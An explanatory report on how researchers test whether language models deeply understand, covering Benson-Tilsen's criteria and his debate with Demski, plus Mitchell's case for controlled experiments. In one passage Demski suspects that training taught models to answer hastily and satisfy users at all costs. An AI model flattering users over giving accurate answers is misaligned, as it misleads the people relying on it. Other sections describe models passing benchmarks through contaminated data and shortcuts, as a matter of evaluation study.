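# Testing Language Models for Deep Understanding

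## What it means to ask whether a language model understands

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. These programs answer medical questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, but researchers disagree about whether they understand any of it. The dispute matters to people forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, because some of them would take real understanding in a model as a sign that AGI is near.

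Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that AGI is probably decades away. He defines AGI as something that changes the world on a large scale the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using the results. A commenter on the essay asked whether there was something specific that language models would not be able to do soon, but that would make him expect AGI substantially earlier if a model did it within three years.

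Benson-Tilsen answered, with some reluctance, that the model would have to understand things deeply. It would find new instances and analogies of an idea, revise the idea to fit facts it was given, and work out what new evidence implied for the idea. This report uses "deep understanding" in that sense. For example, someone who deeply understands the idea of a queue can see that documents waiting at a printer form one, though nobody is standing in line. When she learns that a hospital emergency room sees the sickest patient first, she revises her idea of a queue so that it no longer requires serving people in order of arrival. And when a line has not moved for twenty minutes, she suspects that the counter has closed.

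### How a language model learns

Language models handle text as tokens, short strings of characters that may be words, parts of words or punctuation. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

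Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. During training, developers run the model over a vast collection of text, and at each position a procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. This is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, repeating this across the whole collection, and nobody writes the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry into the program.

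Keller and Eisenmann think that a simple training objective can produce complicated results. They point to evolution, where the simple objectives of survival and reproduction have led to territorial defence and social bonds. The comparison removes one argument against understanding in models, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model understands anything.

Training a language model only to predict text produces a program that continues documents. Developers then train it to answer questions, using examples of instructions with good responses and people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter.

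Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, go through another stage of training. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI much sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, explains it in their 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* For many problems, a computer can check the answer exactly, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of software passes its tests. Developers let the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, keep the chains that lead to correct answers, and train the model to reason more in that way. Demski considers this important because training on checkable problems avoids two limits. A model that only imitates human text can at best do what people have written down in quantity, and a model that learns from human ratings can at best match people's ability to tell a better answer from a worse one. Demski does rely on the good habits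 carrying over, to some extent, to problems without an exact check, which include all three of Benson-Tilsen's abilities.

Using a language model doesn't ordinarily change its weights. Suppose a user writes that a "dorf" is a spoon with a hole in it, then asks whether a dorf would work for soup. The model can answer sensibly because the definition is in its prompt, the text it is currently working from. In a new conversation, the model won't have the definition unless the product around it saved the definition and put it back into the prompt. Lin therefore distinguishes between what is in the weights, what is in the prompt, and what the product stores elsewhere.

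Anyone testing for understanding has to distinguish between these. A model that handles an analogy well may have been trained on text containing that same analogy. When a model revises a concept during a conversation, its weights don't change, which is part of what Benson-Tilsen means when he calls the concepts of language models "fixed".

### Concepts, analogies and passing marks

A concept, such as that of a queue, is an idea that groups many cases together and lets whoever has it draw conclusions about new ones. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) compares the question about machines with the same question about animals and infants, whose concepts researchers must also infer from behavior.

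An analogy applies knowledge from a familiar domain, the source, to a new domain, the target. When someone explains blood vessels to a child by talking about roads, roads are the source and the body is the target. The analogy carries over a pattern of relations, such as a blockage on one route sending traffic down another. Structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of analogy, focuses on such relations.

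A benchmark is a standard set of questions with agreed answers, used to score systems and compare them. For several years researchers used sentences called Winograd schemas as a benchmark for common sense. In one, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until "it" is full, and the system must say what "it" refers to. If "full" is changed to "empty", the answer changes from the cup to the bottle. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the results in her 2021 column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* In a 2016 competition the winning program got 58 per cent right, hardly better than guessing. Five years later models reached about 97 per cent on one set, roughly the human level. Mitchell did not accept this as understanding, because models could answer many of the sentences from word associations alone, such as "fast" with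 sports cars and "slow" with mail trucks.

A fixed task threshold is a task with a passing score chosen in advance as the sign that an ability has been acquired. For example, a newspaper might treat a score of 90 percent on a spelling test as proof that an applicant can write, though the applicant may have passed by memorizing the word list.

A timeline is a person's estimate of how likely something is to happen by different dates. In his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years or so and a further 40 to 45 per cent over the following forty-five years, with a median around 2075. He calls these figures little better than guesses. In the 2025 dialogue, he reports that Demski gave around a 50 per cent chance by 2029 to a general intelligence that improves itself rapidly and without limit. The two men were forecasting slightly different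 events, but they agreed on much of what the models of the time did badly, including novel and creative work, so a good part of the gap between their forecasts must come from how they interpreted those failures.

### Three questions in one word

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, suggest that anyone asking about machine understanding should first write the question as "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is what it is supposed to understand. Neither S nor T is obvious. The system may be a model alone or a model with databases and other tools, and Lin cites a genomics benchmark on which a model with such tools scored 0.83 while models without them scored between 0 and 0.44. The target may be English grammar, falling objects or a patient's anxiety, and success with one is little evidence of success with the others.

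One thing people mean by "understands" is conscious comprehension, some experience of what the words are about. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The girl can use the word well but has not had the experience. If understanding love requires the experience, no examination will show that a model has it, and researchers have not agreed on another way to detect it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which grades the evidence on several mental abilities in models, calls the behavioural evidence on consciousness sparse and treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. Lin distinguishes conscious comprehension from "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks.

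Others ask whether the model works internally as a human mind does, or at least mirrors the structure of what it is modeling. Good performance does not guarantee this. Chen and colleagues describe a system trained on taxi routes. It predicted routes well, but its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets. A model trained on move records from the board game Othello gave a better result. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they edited that internal board, the model's moves changed.

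The evidence on whether language models understand is mixed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes internal features that work somewhat like concepts and, in some cases, compact circuits that replace many memorised facts. It also finds that models run quite different mechanisms in parallel, which departs from human cognition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares the result to a jury whose members change every morning and work from earlier jurors' notes, so that it returns a single verdict although no juror ever grasped the whole case. When a person explains something well, we reasonably expect her to be able to predict it and to say what has gone wrong with it. A model may do each of these by a different mechanism, so its success at one is poor evidence that it can do the others.

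The remaining question is whether the model behaves as someone who understands would. Benson-Tilsen's answer addresses this question, and what follows concerns only it. Behaviour here means much more than a benchmark score, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, while EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION 76 per cent, because the measurements reflect air resistance, which the formula ignores. Anyone who equates understanding with the score would have to conclude that LOOK-UP understands better than EQUATION.

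A tester can still tell the two programs apart from their behaviour by asking about a time that is not in the table. If LOOK-UP has entries for one second and two seconds, it has nothing to return for one and a half, whereas EQUATION gives about 11 metres. Extending the example to the Moon brings it closer to Benson-Tilsen's second ability. A person who knows the formula and learns that gravity there is about a sixth of the Earth's can recalculate every distance by changing *g*, but a person who knows only the table would have to measure the distances again.

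Queloz and Beckmann would object to judging understanding by behaviour alone. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case. The model's score of 95 per cent on a diagnostic benchmark does not tell her whether to believe this diagnosis, and she cannot check its record on similar cases because which cases are similar depends on what the disease is. They argue that she needs to know whether the process that produced the answer was sound. This seems right for her purpose, but a forecaster wants to know what models can do across a wide range of new problems, which is a question about behaviour. There is also still little evidence about how models work internally. *Agentic Large Language Models* rates evidence about the mechanisms behind linguistic understanding as sparse, with circuits found only for narrow tasks, and Chen and colleagues note that inferences about a model's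 internal representations often rely on patterns of performance anyway.

### The debate in 2022 and since

The modern argument took shape before ChatGPT. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey from that year in which 480 language-processing researchers were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Fifty-one per cent agreed and 49 per cent did not. Believers pointed to fluent text and rising benchmark scores. Sceptics replied that training on words teaches a system the form of language without its meaning, and that people readily attribute a mind to anything that talks.

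Mitchell and Krakauer described a case that supports the sceptics. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a benchmark that involves choosing which of two statements fits an argument. A research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the researchers altered the questions so that those words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as chance. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that human understanding is more like having a compact causal theory, which lets people learn concepts from few examples, apply knowledge to new situations and reason by analogy. They judged that the models of 2022 mostly lacked these abilities.

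They also raised a difficulty for their own side of the argument, asking whether it would still make sense to call correlations shortcuts if a large enough mass of them produced abilities equivalent to human understanding. The question has become harder to dismiss. Keller and Eisenmann recount how models exhausted successive language benchmarks, often soon after researchers had built each to be harder than the last, and by 2025 had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They report that what such results show about cognition remains highly disputed.

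Three views on how to test for deep understanding matter most. Benson-Tilsen doubts that any task fixed in advance can reveal it, because a system may come to pass the task for reasons other than deep understanding. Mitchell is more confident in tests, provided they rule out statistical shortcuts and start from infants' basic grasp of objects, space and time. Others, including some of Benson-Tilsen's commenters, hold that understanding comes in degrees and that people who deny that language models understand should name a performance that would change their minds.

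## The view that no fixed task can show deep understanding

Benson-Tilsen warned that someone would eventually show him a language model making an analogy, or applying modus ponens (the rule that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B"), and that he would not care unless he knew more about the context. He is interested in whatever it is in a mind that produces such behaviour. He treats analogies and relevant inferences as outward signs of it, which can appear without it. A task named in advance tests only for such a sign, and there may be a simpler way to produce it.

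### The three behaviours

Benson-Tilsen asks for new instances and analogies, by which he means analogies in domains the model has not met before that carry over a lot from the source. His essay on explicitness, published under his username, tsvibt (2023), gives a good example from the history of mathematics. Évariste Galois studied equations through the rearrangements of their solutions that leave the algebraic relations between them intact. Felix Klein studied geometric spaces through the transformations that preserve their structure. Each thought in terms of his own objects, but later mathematicians saw the same structure in both and called it a group, which is a collection of operations where doing one after another always gives an operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone by an operation in the collection.

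A great deal carries over from the symmetries of shapes to the solutions of equations. There are six ways to pick up an equilateral triangle and set it down again in its own outline, and six ways to rearrange the three solutions of *x*³ = 2 that preserve their algebraic relations. By a theorem about groups, the size of any group inside a finite group divides the size of the larger one. Four does not divide six, so no four of the triangle's symmetries form a group by themselves, and neither do any four of the rearrangements. The same proof covers both cases. Remarking that equations are a bit like triangles would also be an analogy, but it would not lead to any such result.

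The next behaviour Benson-Tilsen describes is reshaping an idea by taking propositions about it as constraints. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil that there is a number *i* whose square is −1, and that the usual rules for adding and multiplying still hold. The pupil can ask what else about numbers has to change. The new number cannot be positive or negative, because the square of any such number is positive, and it isn't zero. So she has to give up the assumption that every number is positive, negative or zero. She has kept most of her old idea, dropped one part, and can explain why that part had to go. Another pupil might memorise "*i*² = −1" and answer plenty of exam questions without doing any of this.

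Reshaping an idea differs from changing one's mind about a fact. In the post *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, Benson-Tilsen describes a reasoner that holds a set of hypotheses and uses the rules of probability to shift its confidence among them as data come in. Much changes in such a reasoner, but he does not call the change deep, because new data only change its confidence in hypotheses it already had. The post is about whether an AI's goals would stay stable, but the contrast also applies to concepts. A pupil who thinks all numbers come in order could revise her confidence in many claims about them without ever arriving at *i*.

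The remaining behaviour is working out what new evidence implies for one's ideas, and the essay on explicitness describes good mathematicians who failed to do this for years. Georg Cantor once made an infinite sequence of arbitrary choices for which no rule was possible. Bertrand Russell later illustrated the difficulty with shoes and socks. Given infinitely many pairs of shoes, one can choose a shoe from each pair by always taking the left one, but no such rule exists for socks. Mathematicians after Cantor kept making choices of the sock kind without noticing that they were assuming anything. Then Ernst Zermelo stated the assumption openly, as the axiom of choice. A mathematician who saw the point learned that any theorem she had long accepted might depend on something she had never agreed to. Researchers worked out which theorems needed the axiom, and unease about it contributed to intuitionism,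 a school that rejects many standard proofs that something exists because they don't show how to construct it.

Anyone can derive statements from an axiom, and most of them will be dull. Benson-Tilsen specifies *relevant* implications, so the ability he has in mind includes noticing which consequences matter to one's existing ideas.

### Fixed, partial concepts

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen describes language models as having "fixed, partial concepts". He thinks a model can, within some scope, combine its concepts in new ways and use them to make new deductions, but that the concepts do not grow and the model does not rework them when a new context requires it. He infers that every trained model has a boundary beyond which it will not recognise or use a new analogy, and that people can go well past that boundary. In his view, more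 training adds more partial concepts but requires a lot of data. He doubts that even continual training, if it worked roughly as training does now, would let a model pick up analogies and rework concepts as quickly as people do.

In the 2025 dialogue, Demski replied that the weights may be fixed, but conceptual work could happen in the text the model writes as it reasons. A model that kept getting better at proving theorems would at some point have to invent abstractions as it reasoned, to suit the problem. Demski also took Benson-Tilsen to believe that models have no fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems rather than draw on stored knowledge. Benson-Tilsen denied this and said he thinks a trained model has a tiny amount of it.

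Because he concedes that models can stretch their concepts a little, one example of a model doing so does not refute him. Nor does one failure show where the limit lies, and he does not measure it.

Benson-Tilsen is more persuasive about what he calls a broken inference. When a person talks fluently about category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, a listener can infer that she probably has an "intuitive physics", as he puts it, for the objects she is talking about. She can recognise the structure where nobody has pointed it out. She can also add or remove a property and have some sense of what would be true of the result. He argues that the same sentences from a language model do not support the same inference.

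This is because people and models learn to produce the sentences in different ways. Developers optimise models for tasks that take little time, have clear scores and come with many examples, such as explaining a textbook topic. Noticing, after some weeks on an unfamiliar problem, that it contains a known structure does not fit that description. A person can hardly learn to talk well about category theory without working through exercises that build the intuitive physics, so people usually acquire both abilities together. A model can learn to talk well about it from an enormous amount of text, and may or may not acquire the intuitive physics as well.

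Demski had seen something similar. When he used a model as an interactive textbook on category theory, he found no flaw in its explanations. But when he asked it to apply the same knowledge in a somewhat novel way, it made basic mistakes, like a student who had memorised the book and skipped the exercises. The two men agreed on this observation, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because Demski had not yet tried the same kind of conversation with a reasoning model. He also suspected that training had taught models to answer too quickly and to satisfy the user at all costs, which would produce the same mistakes in a model that knew the mathematics well enough.

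Inferring understanding from success at a task sometimes fails for people too. In the essay on explicitness, Benson-Tilsen admits that he can define every term in a formula of Solomon Lefschetz's without really knowing what the formula means. The formula assigns a number to a continuous map from a space to itself, and for a large class of spaces, a nonzero number guarantees that the map leaves at least one point where it was. Benson-Tilsen could not have derived that theorem from the formula. He thinks he received the formula "in the wrong order", because someone else had done the work of understanding it and then passed on the result. The same can happen to a language model with almost everything it learns, since people write most of their text after they have finished thinking.

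### Two thresholds and what they missed

The commenter under the essay then proposed specific achievements and asked Benson-Tilsen whether they would surprise him. One was a language model solving a mathematical problem by introducing a novel definition that people could recognise as compelling and useful. Benson-Tilsen replied that he could write a short script to print definitions by filling in a template. Each would describe a topological space in which any subset that has P must also have Q, where P and Q are properties from a long list. (A topological space is a set of points with just enough structure to define continuity without measuring distances.) He guessed that some of the definitions would be both novel and useful, but he would not be very impressed.

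With a list of a hundred properties, such a script would print 9,900 definitions. Two of them might be "every compact subset is closed" and "every dense subset is open", and topologists have studied both kinds of space. Another might be "every finite subset is countable", which the script would print in the same way even though it is true of all spaces and so rules none out.

Whoever reads the printout still has to judge which definitions are worth having, and the threshold missed that work. It also did not account for where the ingredients came from, since every line of the printout relies on the existing idea of a topological space. Quanta Magazine reported in May 2026 that the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen are replacing the most fundamental concept in topology, as the first step in a larger programme to understand why numbers behave as they do. No choice of P and Q could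 lead to that, because the script can only sort topological spaces into kinds. Benson-Tilsen said that a language model would have impressed him if, for example, it had invented one of the usual ways of defining curvature before any person did.

Benson-Tilsen's reply is a little unfair to the commenter, who had asked for a definition that helped to solve a problem. The script only prints definitions, so to meet the proposed threshold it would need to be part of a larger program that tried each one on the problem and checked whether a proof followed. That program might succeed through speed alone, which supports his suspicion of the threshold. But it would also do some of the selecting that the script leaves to its reader, so it is not obvious that he could dismiss it as easily.

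The commenter also proposed a model that could reason correctly with a wide variety of concepts absent from its training data after a few examples or clarifying questions. Benson-Tilsen imagined giving a model two lists, one of red things smaller than a microwave and one of things that are either not red or bigger than a microwave. He had not tried this, but he guessed that a model would pick up the category and could then put a new item on the correct list, or work out that anything on the first list must be red. He called this impressive, "but not that impressive".

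The category may well be new in the sense that nobody had formed it before, but it just joins two old ideas with "and", and a model that already has both does not need to change either. Benson-Tilsen contrasted the category with angular momentum, which he considered a "new thing under the sun".

He had again picked an easy case, although the proposal asked for a wide variety. But the example does expose a gap in the proposal. A category can be absent from the training data even when its parts appear throughout it. To find out whether a model can acquire a new concept, a tester would have to choose one that does not follow directly from old ones. This is difficult, because even angular momentum has a short formula in terms of position and momentum.

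### Algebraic work and originary concepts

Benson-Tilsen calls progress "algebraic" when it comes from manipulating concepts one already has. He expects AI systems to do very impressive things on problems, or parts of problems, that are highly algebraic. He thinks it is much harder for them to come up with many concepts for understanding some material, then treat those concepts as the new material, and keep repeating the process.

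An old puzzle shows the difference between the two kinds of work. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut from a plain eight-by-eight board, and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each lying across two neighbouring squares. Somebody who thinks only about where to put dominoes can try one arrangement after another, and a computer can do the same faster. But if the squares are coloured alternately black and white, as on a chessboard, every domino covers one square of each colour. The two missing corners had the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, which makes the covering impossible. Colour was not part of the question, and somebody had to think of adding it. The remaining work is algebraic and takes a few seconds.

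Benson-Tilsen does not claim to be able to tell how algebraic a problem is by looking at it. Another commenter suggested a system that solved more than 95 per cent of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad without having seen any human mathematics, starting only from the standard axioms of set theory. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be "really crazy to see" and was inclined to adopt it as his standard example. He was much less confident about a system that solved only 25 per cent of the problems, or one that proved only Cantor's theorem (any set has more subsets than members). Any one problem might turn out to have a surprisingly small part that isn't algebraic, but that would be unlikely to explain how a system reinvented most of the definitions mathematicians use.

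This admission creates a difficulty. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that AI was helping to prove new mathematical results at a rapid pace. If Benson-Tilsen can decide that a problem was mostly algebraic after an AI system has solved it, no such result can count against his view. The distinction is useful for testing only if someone classifies the problem beforehand. He suggests that people with a better sense of formal proofs could do this considerably better than he can, so the difficulty may not defeat his view.

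In the dialogue with Demski, Benson-Tilsen draws a related distinction about where a mind's ideas come from. A mind has a concept "originarily" if it worked the concept out for itself instead of copying it, even if others already had the concept. For example, a child forms an idea of chairs largely on her own, and then learns that other people use the word "chair" for them. He says that language models do not learn in this way, and that people who ask whether AGI is close are really asking about the ability to gain ideas originarily.

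He doesn't define this ability as exclusive to people. His earlier *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (published as tsvibt, 2022) defines creativity as a mind's process of creating elements that are new to that mind. He counts search, trial and error, and combining ideas as part of this process. He also describes evolution and automated proof search as creative, though neither is a mind.

But if combining counts, it becomes harder to say what the script and the microwave example lack. One commenter held that creativity is mostly a matter of combining concepts, and that very intelligent people do it faster, with better building blocks and a more efficient search for useful combinations. On this view, a long series of combinations could lead from "red and smaller than a microwave" to angular momentum. Benson-Tilsen answered that comparing clever adults with ordinary ones reveals little, because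 nearly all children already have nearly all of what matters, and adults fail to notice how much a child does in constructing her world. He may be right about children, but a child could still be doing a very good search over combinations, and his 2022 account gives no reason to rule that out.

Testers also face a practical problem, because two people can use the word "chair" equally well however each of them came by the idea. Demski cited an experiment in which researchers trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write out the code for it. He took this as some evidence that models can learn new concepts by induction. Benson-Tilsen thought the models had only attached a label to something they already had, which he considers the unimportant part of learning. The result could not settle their disagreement, because both accepted that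 the models had done the task.

### Why he distrusts benchmarks

Demski asked whether someone could build a benchmark for analogies that reflected these intuitions. Benson-Tilsen doubted that benchmarks were a good way to test the important things. Benchmark builders generally need tasks that are short, have a clearly recognisable right answer, and resemble one another. These features aren't strictly necessary, but in practice it is hard to build a benchmark without them, and he thinks each one makes the score a poorer indication of general intelligence.

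Benson-Tilsen bases his argument on a comparison between evolution and the training of AI systems. A small genetic change might affect the brain so that, over twenty years, it develops into a mind slightly better at passing on its genes. Natural selection can favour the change whether it improves thoughts that take half a second or undertakings that take five years, because selection depends on how the whole organism fares. Training an AI system, by contrast, mostly involves scoring a huge number of brief attempts at tasks. Researchers also try out their ideas on small training runs before they pay for large ones, so they get the most feedback about effects that appear quickly. Benson-Tilsen expects the resulting systems to have gained the abilities that are easiest to reach this way and not much else. A benchmark made of short, clearly scored and similar tasks then tests those same abilities.

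Demski agreed with the comparison and its prediction of uneven abilities, but not with the pessimism about testing. Benson-Tilsen asked him whether his disappointing conversation about category theory had been a test. Demski said it had, and that people could make a benchmark for that sort of thing. He seems at least partly right, because if one person can expose a model's lack of understanding in conversation, several people can write a few hundred questions of the kind that exposed it.

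Tests don't have to be short either, since length is mainly a matter of expense. A commenter under the dialogue, himself sceptical of short timelines, cited work by the evaluation group METR that had found exponential growth, across many domains, in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It is harder to avoid asking similar questions. A person in conversation can follow up a suspicious answer and abandon a line of questioning that is going too smoothly, but a benchmark contains only what its builders thought of. Once they publish it, developers know what kind of thing to train for. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore a good reason to discount a high score on a published set of similar questions, but a much weaker reason to discount a low score, or a model's success on varied problems that an examiner made up after its training had ended.

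### Judgement without a definition

Benson-Tilsen says that he understands the phenomenon he calls understanding "at most pre-theoretically". The main objection to his approach is that if he cannot say what he is looking for, other people cannot check whether a model has it, and he can reject every new performance as not what he meant. Demski worried about a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, named after the habit of crediting God with whatever science has yet to explain. He thought it was easy to keep revising what counts as creative so that it is always whatever AI cannot yet do.

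Benson-Tilsen replies that people constantly, and rightly, rely on judgements they could not express precisely enough to settle a bet, such as whether a defendant acted with intent or whether a project is worth doing. He thinks he should be able to say "you can tell that these AIs don't understand stuff" and have a conversation about it. His critics instead want him to predict a minimal task that they would have to accept as decisive, and that won't turn out to be common in the training data or easy to do without creativity. He doesn't see why he should have to guess all that in advance. When he talks about analogies, he has in mind episodes of hard thinking, his own and other people's, and he hopes his listeners will reflect on similar episodes of theirs. He told Demski that they had not yet grasped "even the basic thing" they were trying to refer to.

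Some of this is correct, because people can recognise a thing long before they can define it. De Benedetto (2025) examined five historical episodes of conceptual progress in science and found that no existing philosophical theory could make sense of them all. He could test the theories against these episodes only because he already recognised the episodes as progress. He then proposed judging a concept partly by its general usefulness for thinking and partly by how well it suits the goals of the scientists who use it. Mathematicians could judge the output of the script or of a language model in the same way, without first agreeing on what understanding is.

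The comparison with criminal intent helps Benson-Tilsen less than he supposes. A court needs more than one juror's sense of what the defendant intended. The prosecution has to say what the defendant meant to do, the defence can offer a more innocent explanation, the jurors have to reach a verdict together, and a higher court may hear an appeal. These procedures make up for the lack of a precise test. Language models could be tested in a similar way, with several experts questioning both models and people without knowing which is which, but Benson-Tilsen relies on what one can just tell and includes no such check.

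It also assumes that informed people will mostly see the same thing, but they do not. One commenter wrote that current models have basically all the tools that a moderately smart person has for generating novel ideas. Benson-Tilsen was astonished and said he felt like the subject of an Asch conformity experiment, in which everyone else in the room gives the same plainly wrong answer about the lengths of some lines. Asch's subjects could have settled the question by measuring the lines, but nobody yet has a comparable way to measure understanding.

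## How thresholds are gamed, and the case for controlled experiments

Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study infants and animals, because these psychologists have also never had a direct measure of understanding and their subjects cannot explain themselves. She made the case in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and in an essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Like Benson-Tilsen, she distrusts benchmark scores because they rarely predict what a model can do in the real world. But she blames this largely on weak experiments, which researchers can improve. She thinks that when a model succeeds at a task, they should consider other explanations for its success and test each one.

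### A horse and a bouncing circle

In 1904 a horse called Clever Hans was famous in Germany for apparently doing arithmetic, reading a clock and identifying composers from their music. He answered by tapping a hoof. Some observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could perform without the trainer, and an official inquiry that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans was reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. The questioners gave these signals without meaning to, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

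Pfungst exposed the mistake by asking ordinary questions under conditions where only a horse that could count would succeed. Harder sums would not have exposed it, because Hans could have tapped out any answer the questioner knew. Mitchell likewise wants more rigorous methods for testing AI, rather than harder benchmarks.

Her other main example shows how long this can take. In 2007 a group of psychologists reported that babies as young as six months prefer characters who help others. The babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When offered both shapes, almost all the babies reached for the helpful triangle. The researchers had checked some other explanations, such as a liking for upward motion. But in 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced at the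 top of the hill in the triangle's scene and did not bounce in the square's. When they moved the bouncing to the square's scene, the babies preferred the square, and when the circle bounced in both, the babies split evenly. The psychologist who led the first study replied in 2015 that subtle differences in the new scenes might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024 researchers in 37 laboratories published a much larger replication and found no significant preference for the helper.

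This history supports Mitchell, but it also shows a limit of her method. The first group ran control experiments, but a control only tests an explanation that somebody has thought of, and nobody published the bouncing explanation for five years. With Mitchell's approach, Benson-Tilsen doesn't have to foresee every way of passing without understanding, because other researchers can propose explanations later, but one good experiment rarely settles anything. Mitchell regrets that AI conferences tend to dismiss this kind of follow-up work as "incremental".

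Mitchell offers six principles for testing. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to anthropomorphize, as when people mistake a terrified monkey's expression for a smile. They should doubt their hypotheses and run control experiments. They should vary the test items in ways that would not trouble anyone with the ability, and examine how the system arrives at its answers. They should distinguish between competence and performance, because a system can have an ability and still fail the task for an unrelated reason. They should also study failures and publish disappointing results.

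A model can have a competence that its performance on a test does not show. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies under about nine months did not know that hidden objects still exist, because they do not search for a toy under a cloth. Many later researchers believe that younger babies do know this, but forget about the toy or cannot coordinate the movements. Hu and Frank found a similar gap in 2024 when they tested several small language models. The probabilities that the models gave to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the models did badly when asked to judge which sentences were grammatical.

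### How a model passes without the ability

A language model can pass a benchmark most easily if it has already seen the answers. Researchers usually publish their benchmarks on the web, where developers collect training text, so a model may be trained on the answers and reproduce them when tested. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a 2024 Science News article by Ananya, reports that OpenAI admitted parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, were in GPT-4's training data. The admission does not reveal how much the overlap affected GPT-4's scores, and outsiders can seldom find out because companies keep most of their training data private.

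Nouha Dziri and her colleagues avoided this problem by choosing some of the training data themselves. They trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two, keeping some back for testing. The model was nearly perfect on the problems it had trained on and did much worse on the others. Its intermediate steps showed that it could reach a correct final answer through completely wrong steps. The team estimated that adding problems of five digits by five would take about 8.1 billion examples and cost over $12 million, whereas a child who has learned long multiplication can multiply longer numbers without further examples.

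A model can piece together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data, even if it never saw the exact question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, calls this "approximate retrieval". It makes new models' results on old tests hard to interpret. Since 1983, psychologists have used stories to test children's grasp of other minds. In one, someone's chocolate is moved to another cupboard while he is out, and the child has to say where he will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study that collected many such tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal remarks, but critics replied that the tests could have been in its training data.

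A model can guess the answers to some questions even if it has never seen them. The Winograd schemas, proposed in 2012, were meant to be "Google-proof", so that nobody could find the answers by searching text. But in one pair of sentences, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the speaker then has to get "it" either removed or repaired. As with the sports cars and mail trucks, word association is enough to find the answer, because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees.

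In 2021 Yanai Elazar and his colleagues tested this explanation. They turned the sentences into nonsense, so that common sense could not help anyone answer. RoBERTa, a language model that had scored above 80 per cent on the originals in some cases, still got at least 60 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. The sentences must therefore have contained clues that had nothing to do with their meaning. But most of RoBERTa's lead over guessing disappeared along with the meaning, so these clues don't explain its whole score.

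Newer models also give right answers for bad reasons. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) tests reasoning about time with newly generated questions and checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Two mid-sized models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, reached the correct answer without valid reasoning more often than any other models compared, on average 56 and 52 times at each of six levels of difficulty. When only answers with valid reasoning counted, the two scored 67 and 67.5 per cent, so the larger model did only half a point better with more than twice as many weights.

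Developers can also train a model on the kind of question a test contains. After the weaknesses of the Winograd schemas came to light, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released a replacement called WinoGrande, with 44,000 sentences. They paid people online to write the sentences and used a simple AI program to discard those that were too easy. Models that had matched people on the old sentences did much worse on the new ones. Mitchell reported in her 2021 column for Quanta Magazine that over the next two years the best models rose to nearly 90 per cent, against 94 per cent for people, but only after being trained on thousands of WinoGrande sentences.

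Practice isn't necessarily cheating, since pupils who work through past papers often learn the subject too. Mitchell attributed the improvement almost entirely to larger models and more training data, so practice may have contributed little. But the scores also depended on how answers were scored. Another study used only sentences that still had a twin, a slightly changed version with the opposite answer, and gave credit only when a model got both right. Scored this way, the models were much less accurate than people.

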